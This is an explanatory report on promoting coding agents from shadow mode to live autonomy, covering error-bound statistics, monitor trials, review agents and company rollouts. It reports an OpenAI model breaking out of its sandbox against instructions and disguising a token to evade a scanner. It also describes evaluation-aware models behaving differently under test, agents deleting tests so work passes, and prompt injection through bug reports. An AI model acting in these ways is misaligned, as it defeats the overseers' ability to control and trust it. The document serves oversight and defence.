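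### Dependent tasks and repeated checks

The 300 tasks may also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they resemble each other. Suppose they consist of 30 batches of ten tickets, and each batch repeats one small change in ten parts of the shop's website. An agent that gets the first ticket right will probably get the other nine right. In the extreme case, the tickets in a batch always succeed or fail together, so the shop has only 30 independent results and a bound of 10%.

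Results from tasks in the same batch are usually partly correlated. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tasks in each batch and *r* is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. With batches of ten and an *r* of 0.2, 300 tasks count as about 107 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 2.8%. Results may also be correlated because tickets touch the same files or come from the same badly written specification. The error margins in METR's maintainer study may be somewhat too narrow because it treated all its patches as independent, although several models had attempted the same 95 issues.

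Repeated checks can make a record look better than it is. Suppose the shop promotes the agent as soon as it completes 300 clean tasks in a row, and restarts the count after every failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of completing its first 300 tasks without a failure. But because the count restarts, it will reach 300 in a row after about 1,900 tasks on average. At 1,000 tasks a month, that takes less than two months, and by then the agent will probably have had several failures that the final count leaves out.

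The simplest protection is to fix the number of tasks in advance and count every failure. If the team wants to look at the data earlier, it can plan the looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one. With five planned looks, it could use a 99% upper bound on the failure rate each time, which is about 4.6/*n* after *n* tasks with no failures. The chance of wrongly accepting an agent whose failure rate is above the limit then stays at or below 5% across all five looks. The team would need 460 tasks with no failures, instead of 300, to claim a bound of 1%.

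### Severity, kinds of task and new models

A single failure rate counts ten wrong colours on a settings page the same as ten leaked passwords, which could ruin the company. The team should define a few levels of severity before the trial and calculate a separate bound for each. No realistic trial is long enough for the worst level. If the company could not survive even one leak a year and expects 12,000 tasks a year, it would need about 36,000 clean tasks just to bring the bound down to one leak a year. It has to prevent such failures by limiting what the agent can reach, as the sandbox does.

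Merge rates also vary by kind of work. In the first AIDev comparison, Codex had a merge rate of 88.6% for documentation, compared with about 65% overall. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found higher merge rates for documentation and build settings than for work on a program's functions. Some of this difference may be due to reviewers, who have less reason to worry about mistakes in documentation.

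Suppose the shop's 300 clean tasks are 240 documentation updates, 45 ordinary bug fixes and 15 changes to payment code. The bound is about 1.3% for documentation, 7% for bug fixes and 18% for payment code. (The payment figure uses the exact formula because 3/*n*, which gives 20%, is less accurate for so few tasks.) A manager who sees only "300 tasks, no failures" could easily approve the agent for payment code, where it has almost no record. If payment code matters most, the shop should sample it more heavily than the rest instead of waiting for enough payment tickets to arrive.

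A new model version should reset the count, because the bound applies only to the system that did the tasks. A newer model can improve overall but make more errors of one kind. METR's maintainers accepted a much higher share of patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found that more of the newer model's patches passed the tests without properly solving the issue. New instructions, tools or permissions can also change an agent's behaviour, and a provider may update a model without changing its name.

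A full reset with each new model is impractical if providers release models every few months and a trial takes 15 weeks, because an agent could be replaced before finishing its trial. A reasonable alternative is to keep the old tickets, starting code and reviewed fixes, and run the new model on them straight away. Within days, the team can see whether the new version fails where the old one succeeded. Fresh tasks are still necessary, because the new model may have seen the old ones in training and the team may have tuned its instructions to them. But the replay results can help the team identify which kinds of task need the most new evidence. Until the team has that evidence, the old bound is only a reason to expect good results from the new model.

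### A pre-registered shadow run

People who want their system to succeed can easily find reasons to call a trial a success. Scientists guard against this with pre-registration, which means writing down the analysis and the criteria before seeing the data. Wu pre-registered a shadow run in the summer of 2026 and published the results in October.

The system being tested was a monitor, not a coding agent. It read the digests and analyses that an AI system wrote for its user, and looked for errors that had been written up as sensible text. In an earlier incident, for example, the AI system had turned some error pages into an analysis of a "platform crisis". The monitor applied five fixed rules, and a language model examined anything they flagged. In shadow mode, the monitor's warnings appeared in a separate part of a daily report and did not affect the system's quality scores or alert anyone.

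The monitor raised a false alarm on its first day because a rule for detecting repeated filler text flagged a star rating that about ten sources shared. In live use, the alarm would have come back every day. Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the registered trial then ran from 30 June to 25 July without a warning.

Wu had set three conditions for taking the monitor live: every recurring false alarm had to be fixed, the monitor had to have either caught a real fault or stayed quiet, and quiet days had to involve almost no model use. The monitor met all three. Leaving the first day out of the count was fair because the trial was meant to test the corrected version.

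Twenty-six days without a false alarm is still a small sample. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 11% on the daily rate of false alarms, or roughly three a month. This bound is calculated here from Wu's data and does not appear in the paper. It assumes the days are independent, but the monitor read much the same sources every day, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The quiet days provide even less evidence that the monitor would catch a real fault, because a broken monitor would also have stayed quiet. Wu had tested the monitor separately on recorded and invented examples, where its fixed rules caught all six faults of known types but none of the four faults of new types. In the live period that followed, the monitor gave no warnings on the 12 days with usable data. Wu had promised in advance not to present silence as success, so the share of correct warnings was reported as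 undefined rather than as evidence that there had been no errors.

While preparing for the decision, Wu discovered that the test suite had been writing made-up failures into the monitor's production history for about two months. The setting meant to make the monitor live was also not connected, so switching it on would have changed nothing. A coding team could make the same mistakes, and should check that its record contains only real runs before calculating anything from it.

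The pre-registration was weaker than it would be in a scientific trial. Nobody outside the project reviewed the rules, and Wu acknowledges building the monitor, judging it and writing the paper with Anthropic's Claude. The paper also gives conflicting dates for the final analysis rules. Its summary places them before the live period, but its main text dates them to 31 July, several days after the monitor went live, though before Wu had read the live data. A company could avoid both problems by giving its written criteria to someone outside the agent's team before the first ticket arrives. The criteria should state how many tasks the trial will include, how the team will sample them, what counts as harmful, and which changes to the agent will restart the count.

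## Why might an agent do worse once its work is live?

In shadow mode, an agent works on tasks that nobody prepared for it. In an isolated test, the team chooses the tickets and sets up the environment, so the test mostly reveals problems that somebody thought to include. Shadow tickets arrive as customers and support staff wrote them, often several at once, while package services slow down and other developers change the code. These conditions expose more faults, but they still differ from those the agent will face once its changes take effect.

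### What shadow runs catch that isolated tests miss

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured the difference with a simulated robot arm that could grasp, align and place objects. They created 42 new versions of these skills. Eighteen were improvements, and 24 had deliberate faults, such as requesting wider permissions or retrying failed movements too often.

Each new version first went through a check of its declared inputs and permissions. In the sandbox stage, it then ran alone on prepared tasks with added noise, delays and tool failures. In the shadow stage, it received the same inputs as the version already in use, but only the old version controlled the arm. About 60% of the detected faults came up in the sandbox stage and the other 40% in the shadow stage.

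| Kind of fault | Found in isolated tests, per run | Found only in shadow, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour drifting towards or past policy limits | 24 | 17 |
| Stalls | 18 | about 7 (implied by the totals) |
| Weaker recovery from failure | 6 | 0 |
| Unstable retries | 0 | 8 |

Isolated tests missed every case of unstable retries, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the timing of live inputs. They also estimated that without the shadow stage, the share of activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour would rise from zero to about 6%, while the arm's success rate would hardly change. A team that watched only the success rate would not notice the rise in unsafe behaviour.

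The 40% figure is specific to this experiment, in which the researchers planted the faults and even the "live" inputs came from a simulator. The percentages count detections, about 80 per run, so the same faulty version was probably counted several times.

The lesson about timing probably applies to coding agents too. If a package service that normally answers in a second takes a minute under heavy load, an agent may start the same download five times or give up on running the tests. The automatic comparison carries over less well, because patches are much harder to compare than robot movements. The experiment also compared new and old versions of one skill, which is closer to replacing an agent's model than to comparing an agent with a developer.

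A version that passed both stages could still become unsafe. When the researchers disturbed the arm after activation, the system restored a safe earlier version in only about 80% of attempts.

### Steps that shadow mode leaves out

In shadow mode, the agent's change stops before it reaches the real write path, so nobody learns whether the remaining steps work. Suppose the agent's fix for the discount bug adds a column to the shop's table of orders. The change finishes immediately in the sandbox, where the table holds a hundred invented orders. In production the table holds 40 million, and the database locks it for several minutes while customers are trying to pay.

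The code may also depend on services that behave differently in production. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test whose mock service ignores rate limits, which cap how many requests the real service accepts in a given time. A discount fix that contacts the payment provider twice per order could pass such a test but fail during a sale.

An OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), shows how far a mismatched environment can distort a forecast. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release.

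The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test and production environments. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environments had been identical. These forecasts covered chat conversations, and a coding agent depends on many more outside systems.

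A shadow evaluation can test the write itself. The shop can also test the agent's patch on a database copy of realistic size, and run the patched software on copied production traffic with side effects suppressed. Each step brings the test closer to production, but only a canary release would show how customers react.

### Damage that builds up over many changes

In shadow mode, every ticket starts from the developers' code, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier work. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of doing so in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes, as in shadow mode, and once from their own, as they would after going live.

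Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap grew to 14 points when all tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. In one project, an agent split its input into lines in a way that failed the hidden tests for the first task. It reused the faulty logic in the second task and failed again, but it solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

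Most of the damage came from such inherited faults. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed earlier tests. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task was not already solved, which suggests that agents' code was not otherwise harder for agents to build on. But most of the projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and three tasks are too few to show what happens over a year. Pan and colleagues measured the effect on later agents but not on human developers.

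*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found signs that code quality declines gradually as agents keep extending their own work. Agents wrote a program from scratch and then extended it through three to eight sets of requirements, without seeing the test suite. In 77% of runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. The share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5% of runs. Instructions to write better code made the first version up to about a third less verbose, but quality then declined at the same rate as without them.

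These measures describe the code's structure, so they don't prove that it would be harder to maintain. The agents also worked without reviewers, who might have objected. Still, a shadow trial that restarts from the developers' code for each ticket cannot detect this kind of decline.

A team can test whether the agent does worse when it builds on its own earlier patches by letting those patches accumulate in a separate branch. The agent would attempt a sample of related tickets twice, once from the developers' code and once from its own branch. The team should also run the tests from each developer's merged fix on the agent's version. This check becomes harder after promotion, because developers no longer write their own fixes and tests for tickets the agent handles alone.

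### People respond to a live agent

In shadow mode, the agent usually submits a patch and gets no feedback. In live work, a reviewer may ask for changes, such as handling gift cards as well as discounts. The agent might then rewrite the function that calculates every total and introduce a rounding error, which the reviewer might miss because they are checking only the gift-card change. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people often discover what they want only after seeing a first version, so the task itself may also change during review.

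Feedback could also improve the agent's work, in which case a shadow record would underrate the agent. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns of conversation, but those early experiments did not involve code review. A team can test this by having reviewers comment on some of the patches in its weekly random sample. The agent then revises those patches, and the reviewers recheck each one in full, including the parts they did not ask the agent to change.

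Promotion is also likely to change the agent's work. If it has fixed small bugs well for months, developers may start giving it tasks they find tedious or difficult, such as moving the shop to a new payment provider. A clean record on small bugs is little evidence that it can do that job. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 and then meets its first four-figure refund. They recommend that the agent pass the case to a person.

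The shop could apply the same rule to code by letting the agent work live only on the kinds of task in its record and keeping other tickets in shadow mode. Software can help by flagging tickets unlike any the agent has handled before, but it may miss a ticket that looks routine but has serious consequences, such as a one-line change to the tax rate.

Attackers may also change their behaviour. Someone who hides instructions in a bug report gains little from an agent whose patches nobody merges, although the agent might still leak information from its sandbox. Once the agent can merge code, the same report could put the attacker's code into the shop's checkout. Months of shadow work without an attack are therefore weak evidence that the agent can resist one.

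Coding agents sometimes call for software packages that don't exist, and according to Krentsel and colleagues, attackers already exploit this by registering the invented names in advance. In a shadow run, a malicious package reaches only the sandbox, but a merged patch can carry it into production.

The shop can restrict the agent to approved packages and give it only the permissions each task needs. Before promotion, the staff can plant harmless instructions in copies of real tickets, for example to add a particular comment to a file, and count how often the agent obeys. This tests only the tricks the staff think of, and a determined attacker may find others.

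### Can the agent tell that its work has no effect?

An agent might behave better in shadow mode because it has worked out that it is being evaluated, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If it would report a failed test when it suspects an evaluation but hide one in live work, its shadow record will make it look more honest than it is.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how models' behaviour changes when they think they are being tested. They added or removed passages in the models' written reasoning that identified the situation as a test, then measured how often the models acted covertly, such as by breaking a rule and concealing it. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them.

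Later results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2026 study of open-weight models in which similar changes had at most small effects on the models' answers. It also cites evidence that learning about evaluations in training may make models behave more safely, even if they never mention a test.

A team therefore can't rule out test awareness by searching the agent's reasoning for the word "test". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being tested during evaluations and during real use, gives the same warning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. A simple program could use that activity to tell test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the activity contained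 the distinction, but not that the models acted on it.

Real tickets are probably much harder to recognise as tests than benchmark tasks are. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, and it identified at least 98.9% of runs from conventional evaluations, including coding benchmarks, as tests. Those runs often contained obvious signs, such as a request for a file named "solution.py". The model classified only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and the rate for replies generated from real conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that.

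The same researchers also simulated coding work, using about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI's own staff. A language model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. This simulator had a copy of the code from the time of each run, the record of the original run, examples of past tool responses, and read-only network access. The researchers used another model to distinguish the simulated runs from the real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

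GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in the simulated and real coding runs. This is the closest of these results to a direct comparison between shadow and live work. It is reassuring about common kinds of misbehaviour but less informative about rare ones. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

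The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that an agent can sometimes tell from the task that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to distinguish the institute's real use of the coding agent Claude Code from simulated runs of similar tasks. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could readily identify scenarios as tests when they offered an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, often because the work was unusually sensitive.

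The institute found no sabotage in those scenarios, but it cautions that a model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident it won't be caught. A coding agent could similarly treat a routine ticket as real but suspect a test when it finds a password to the customer database. A shadow run is weaker evidence of how the agent would act in the second case, where its conduct matters more.

It is still an inference that this makes agents behave worse after promotion. The experiments show that models can recognise many tests, and that in some models reasoning about a test affects covert behaviour. They don't show that a coding agent notices it is in shadow mode and behaves differently as a result. An agent might find clues, such as a payment service that always responds instantly or a database full of invented names. It could also mistake real systems for part of an exercise, as Claude models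 did in Anthropic's hacking tests.

A team can reduce the clues that a run is in shadow mode by using the same instructions, tools and response formats in shadow and live work. GitHub's design helps because the agent receives only a receipt for its request in either case. The team can also use a separate model to try to tell shadow logs from live ones, then remove the differences that identify the shadow runs. For rare and serious actions, the team should rely on permissions that block them rather than on the agent's record of good conduct.

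### Why more review may not help

Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding reviewers, human or automated, cannot close these gaps if all the reviewers work from the same material. Let *P* be the program, *R* the written requirements, and *M* the team's assumptions about the environment where the program will run. Tests and reviewers can check whether *P* satisfies *R* under *M*, but the organisation wants to know whether *P* will do what people intend in the real world. The answers can differ because *R* may leave out part of what people intend, and *M* may leave out part of the world.

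In one example, an AI system had to speed up a program that stores and returns data. The new version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated them when asked. Nobody had thought to write down that the program must keep whatever its users give it.

The same thing could happen with the discount bug. Suppose the shop's employees are entitled to two discounts, but the ticket doesn't say so. The agent limits every order to one discount, the tests pass, and five reviewers compare the patch with the ticket and approve it. The fifth reviewer is no more likely to notice the problem than the first, because they all rely on the same ticket. By contrast, if each reviewer had an independent 20% chance of missing an ordinary mistake, all five would miss it only about once in 3,000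 times (0.2⁵).

Krentsel and colleagues accept that extra reviewers catch ordinary defects, suspicious shortcuts and invented packages. Their argument is also weaker when a reviewer knows things the documents leave out. A developer who has worked on the checkout for years may remember the employee discount, and her objection is new evidence about what the shop wants. They argue from examples and don't measure how often failures come from missing requirements or false assumptions, so a team can't use the paper to decide how much to spend on review and how much on other checks.

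Shadow mode provides some of the missing evidence about intent, because the developer may learn about the employee discount from the sales team and preserve it in her own fix. But shadow mode provides very little evidence about how the agent's code would behave in production, since the code never runs there.

To gather that evidence, Krentsel and colleagues recommend putting the code itself through a replay, a shadow run and a canary release, with a tested way to reverse the change. They also recommend software that checks the team's assumptions while the program runs. For example, if the discount fix relies on the payment provider responding within two seconds, a monitor could switch the fix off when responses take longer. Even after a successful release, a slow payment provider or an unusual order may expose a fault months later, because the program has only been shown to work under the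 conditions it has run in so far.

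## How do organisations move an agent from shadow mode to wider autonomy?

An organisation promotes an agent by giving it a new permission, such as opening real pull requests. The agent's record has to support that particular permission. Published accounts of such promotions are scarce. In most documented rollouts, the company extended a tool to more people or repositories while developers kept supervising its work.

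### GitHub's ladder

GitHub recommends four steps for its Agentic Workflows: report-only mode, staged mode, shadow evaluation and direct writes to production. In report-only mode, the agent describes what it found and changes nothing, which is enough to see whether it understands the task. Staged mode lets the team judge what the agent would do. A shadow evaluation tests whether the writes work, and direct writes show how well the results work in real use.

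Not every workflow needs all four stages. An agent that labels incoming issues makes one simple write that anyone can undo, so a team that likes the previewed labels can skip the shadow evaluation and let the agent apply them. A workflow that only copies version numbers between repositories makes hardly any decisions, but GitHub recommends a shadow evaluation for writes that cross repositories, so its team could reasonably start with one. A team can also skip report-only mode if the agent only produces a patch, since the preview contains everything a report would.

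The team should promote the same workflow it tested, because if the instructions change, the team would have to build a new track record. GitHub also advises keeping the shadow target small and disposable. A spare repository kept for years needs its own maintenance, and people may start to treat its contents as the real state of the project.

GitHub's guide gives no pass mark for any step and no rule for moving an agent back to an earlier one, so each team has to set its own.

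### Dependency updates, step by step

Suppose the online shop's software uses several hundred third-party packages, and about 25 of them release a new version each week. For each release, somebody has to update the version number, run the tests and fix any code that the new version breaks. This is a good first job for an agent because it comes up often and CI catches many of the failures. The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

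| Step | What the agent produces | Promotion test | Demotion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | A weekly list of outdated packages, with a prediction of which updates will break the shop's code | For four weeks, the list contains every update the developers made, and its predictions are mostly right | The list omits a known security fix (the shop switches the agent off and corrects it) |
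| Staged mode | A preview of a pull request for each update | Reviewers find no harmful change in 60 randomly chosen previews | The agent deletes or weakens a test to make an update pass |
| Shadow evaluation | Pull requests in a spare repository | The agent handles every situation on a fixed checklist | A write reaches anything except the spare repository |
| Direct writes | Real pull requests that a developer must approve | Reviewers find no harmful change in the first 300, after which the agent may merge some updates itself | A harmful update reaches customers, or developers revert six updates in 100 |

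The amount of evidence needed depends on how much damage the agent could do at the next step. By the rule of three, 60 clean previews put an upper bound of 5% on the rate of harmful updates. That is tolerable when the next steps are a spare repository and then pull requests that a developer must approve. Before the agent merges anything itself, the shop wants 300 clean updates, which lower the bound to 1%. At 25 updates a week, this takes 12 weeks. It adds little work because a developer has to review each pull request anyway, but an update counts only if the developer really reads it.

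The shadow evaluation uses a checklist because the agent's faults tend to recur in the same situations. The organisation starts two runs at once to see whether both open a pull request for the same package. It also leaves an old pull request open to see whether the agent duplicates it, and cuts off the package service halfway through a run. If the agent fails any of these tests, it does not get wider autonomy.

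A single harmful change should lead to demotion immediately. A slow decline is harder to detect, because a sound agent also has bad months. Suppose developers normally revert 2% of the agent's updates. If the updates are independent, the chance of exactly *k* reverts among 100 updates is

C(100, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* updates from 100. Adding these chances up shows that three or more reverts will occur in about 32% of months even if nothing has changed, but six or more in only 1.5%. A trigger of three would therefore demote a sound agent several times a year. With a trigger of six, if the true rate rises to 8%, the shop has an 82% chance of noticing within the first 100 updates. By then at least six bad updates have already gone through, so this rule only suits faults that the shop can afford.

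### Making a demotion take effect

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases. It advises organisations to evaluate the agent continuously and use the results to decide when to expand its role and when to roll it back. It also recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a ban on agents changing their own permissions.

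It warns that some systems check permissions only when the agent starts, so an old approval can remain in force after circumstances change. This matters particularly for demotion. If the shop changes a setting to demote its agent but a running session keeps its old access token, the agent can still open pull requests. The shop should also cancel the token and confirm that the next attempted write fails.

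The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out work such as payment code, however long an agent's record. The guide gives no numerical thresholds and no evidence that phased deployment prevents incidents, so organisations can't use it to determine how long each phase should last.

### Zup: each developer decides

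At the Brazilian software company Zup, developers decide when to give the agent more autonomy. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeGen, which runs on developers' own machines. In approval mode, the agent can read files freely, but the developer has to confirm every edit and command. In autonomous mode, it works with few interruptions. Developers usually began in approval mode and switched to autonomous mode when they felt confident, with no deadline or required score.

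Unlike shadow mode, approval mode changes the developer's real files once they confirm an edit. Developers can see each action before the agent takes it, but only one at a time. Zup therefore added a planning mode for complex tasks, in which the agent lists its steps and the developer can change or reject the plan before the agent changes any files.

Zup applies consistent rules across all of the agent's tools, because blocking one tool achieves little when another can do the same job. It logs every command and can require confirmation for each one, block particular commands or switch off the command tool. The shop would need similarly consistent rules when it lets its agent open pull requests but not merge them, because an agent that can push code to the main branch from the command line can bypass that restriction.

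Pinto and colleagues report observations without a control group. They don't say how many developers switched to autonomous mode, how long they took to switch, or whether errors increased afterwards. The switch also doesn't distinguish between kinds of task, so a developer who came to trust the agent on documentation can leave it in autonomous mode for a database change. Pinto and colleagues leave open whether software could instead set the level of oversight for each task, based on its complexity, the agent's past success and how easily someone could undo the action.

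### ByteDance: a pilot with preset criteria

ByteDance made its decision centrally. *BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that corrects lint warnings. The system follows a fixed sequence, so it is simpler than a coding agent, which chooses its own steps. A model writes a patch, and the system applies it and repeats the check. If the warning is still there, the model tries again, up to three times. The developer then sees the patch beside the code under review and can accept, change or reject it.

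ByteDance ran a small pilot until May, then extended the system to nearly all active repositories once the system had met "predefined performance metrics". During the pilot, senior engineers checked fixes from real work by hand, and accuracy rose from 73.7% to 84.8%. Setting the criteria beforehand made it harder to declare success on weak results, but ByteDance hasn't published the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were. The company retrained the model every week on feedback from the pilot, so the early results describe versions it had replaced before the full rollout.

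Adoption was difficult to measure because few developers clicked the button to adopt a patch, preferring to make corrections in their own editors. ByteDance instead counted a suggestion as adopted only if all of it appeared in the code the developer finally submitted. This is stricter than counting clicks, but it can also count fixes that the suggestion didn't cause. Many lint errors have one obvious correction, such as deleting an unused import, and a developer who never looked at the suggestion would write the same thing. A shadow run could measure how often this happens by withholding suggestions for a random sample of warnings and counting how many match the submitted code anyway.

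By that measure, developers had adopted fixes for more than 12,000 issues, and about 1,000 developers adopted at least one a week. Like Meta with its repair agent, ByteDance widened the system's reach but left the final decision to people. When a developer rejected a fix for a possible number overflow because it also reworded an error message and added unnecessary return statements, the team restricted the system's edits to the places the warning concerned.

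### Microsoft: adoption through colleagues

Microsoft's rollout in early 2026 is the largest of these. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of the company's engineers from 5 January to 29 April. Microsoft offered these engineers two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

The strongest predictor of whether an engineer tried Copilot CLI was whether colleagues already used it. The odds that an engineer would try it in a given week were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people who shared their manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks as when none had. This may be because engineers copied each other, or only because similar engineers work together, and the study can't distinguish these explanations. Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor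 were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they had a familiar tool to go back to.

The researchers also used the output of engineers who never adopted either agent to estimate how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the agents. The adopters merged 24% more than that estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. As a check, they repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect.

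The adopters chose to use the agents, however, and something else about them may have changed in January. Counting merged pull requests also favours small ones and may miss a decline in quality, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge. They work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. The study is useful evidence of what a company might gain from live agents that engineers supervise, but it didn't test whether the agents could work without supervision.

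### OpenAI's pause and partial restoration

OpenAI withdrew access to one of its models in 2026 and later restored some of that access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which the company had designed to work alone for very long periods. A limited group inside the company used it under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

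In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Instead, it followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit them as a pull request on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and opened the pull request. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions. Revoking an agent's permissions doesn't always undo the effects of its earlier actions.

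In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token in its code, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and had the program join them later. Each step could pass a check that examines one action at a time.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions in long sessions and made the model's actions more visible to users. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

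That judgement seems generous in one case, where the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. This is the company's own account, and it contains no counts of incidents or sessions.

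A monitor also protects only the runs it covers, and OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A company that restores an agent under a new monitor should check that the agent is monitored everywhere else it runs.

The shop could use replays in the same way. Suppose its dependency agent deleted a failing test in one out of five runs on a particular update, and the shop has since corrected the instructions. One clean replay proves little, since the old agent would also have passed four times out of five. An agent that still had the fault would pass 14 replays in a row only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Even after 14 clean replays, the agent should return to staged mode first, because the replays cover only a fault the shop already knows about.

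### Merging without human approval

Even when an agent writes directly, a person can stay in control if the agent can only open pull requests that someone has to approve. If the team lets the agent merge its own changes, the remaining checks are CI and perhaps a second agent that reviews the code. Some engineers use the term "lights-off" software factory for a project in which AI both writes and reviews the code.

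Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested whether review agents are good enough for this. They built 1,000 review tasks by searching the history of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, then finding the pull request that introduced each bug. The agent received the code as it stood at the time, without being told about the bug, and listed its findings in order of severity. Three language models decided by majority vote whether any of the first five findings described the known bug.

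The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Copilot CLI, found 71.9% of the bugs at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those discovered only later.

In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, human reviewers score 50% by design, because half of the tasks contain bugs that reviewers caught and half contain bugs that they missed. The 82.1% given for a person and an agent together also comes from this design, as the average of 100% and 64.2%. The results show that the agent would catch many bugs that people miss, but not that it is a better reviewer than a person. A team that replaced its reviewers with the agent would lose about a fifth of the bugs those reviewers catch.

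The combined figure also depends on the assumption that people use the agent's findings well. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI help found a greater number of minor problems, but not of serious ones. The paper argues for keeping people in charge of the decision at each stage of review.

Yang and colleagues added 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company, and the agents performed up to 25.5% worse on these. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the company's code. Finding the others required knowing the project, reading other files or running a test. Most companies considering automatic merging would use it on private code.

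The leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Running code made up about 8% of their steps. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as correct in both a code comment and the pull request description. This weakness could matter more when an agent also writes the pull request, because its description will probably sound confident whether or not the code works.

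The cyber security agencies recommend approval by several agents for decisions with moderate stakes, and by several agents and a person when the stakes are high. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra agents add only modest protection. Combining five separate reviews by the same model improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while telling one agent to report more findings improved it by up to 5.8% at about 10% more cost. Krentsel and colleagues would predict a modest gain from adding reviewers who all work from the same material.

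Every task in the benchmark contains a bug, so the benchmark can't measure how often a review agent would block a good change. The best agent wrote about six comments per review, so if a team required a review with no comments, hardly anything might merge automatically. If the team ignored minor comments, it would need to know how many real bugs it was ignoring. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports lights-off operation only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and that an accountable person should make the final decision on anything important.

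A review agent is less likely to find faults in dependency updates, even though these updates look like ideal candidates for wider autonomy. The pull request may change only a version number, while the fault is inside the package. Suppose 2% of the shop's 100 updates a month contain a fault that the tests miss. If a review agent caught 72% of these faults, about one would reach production every two months. If it caught only half, one a month would.

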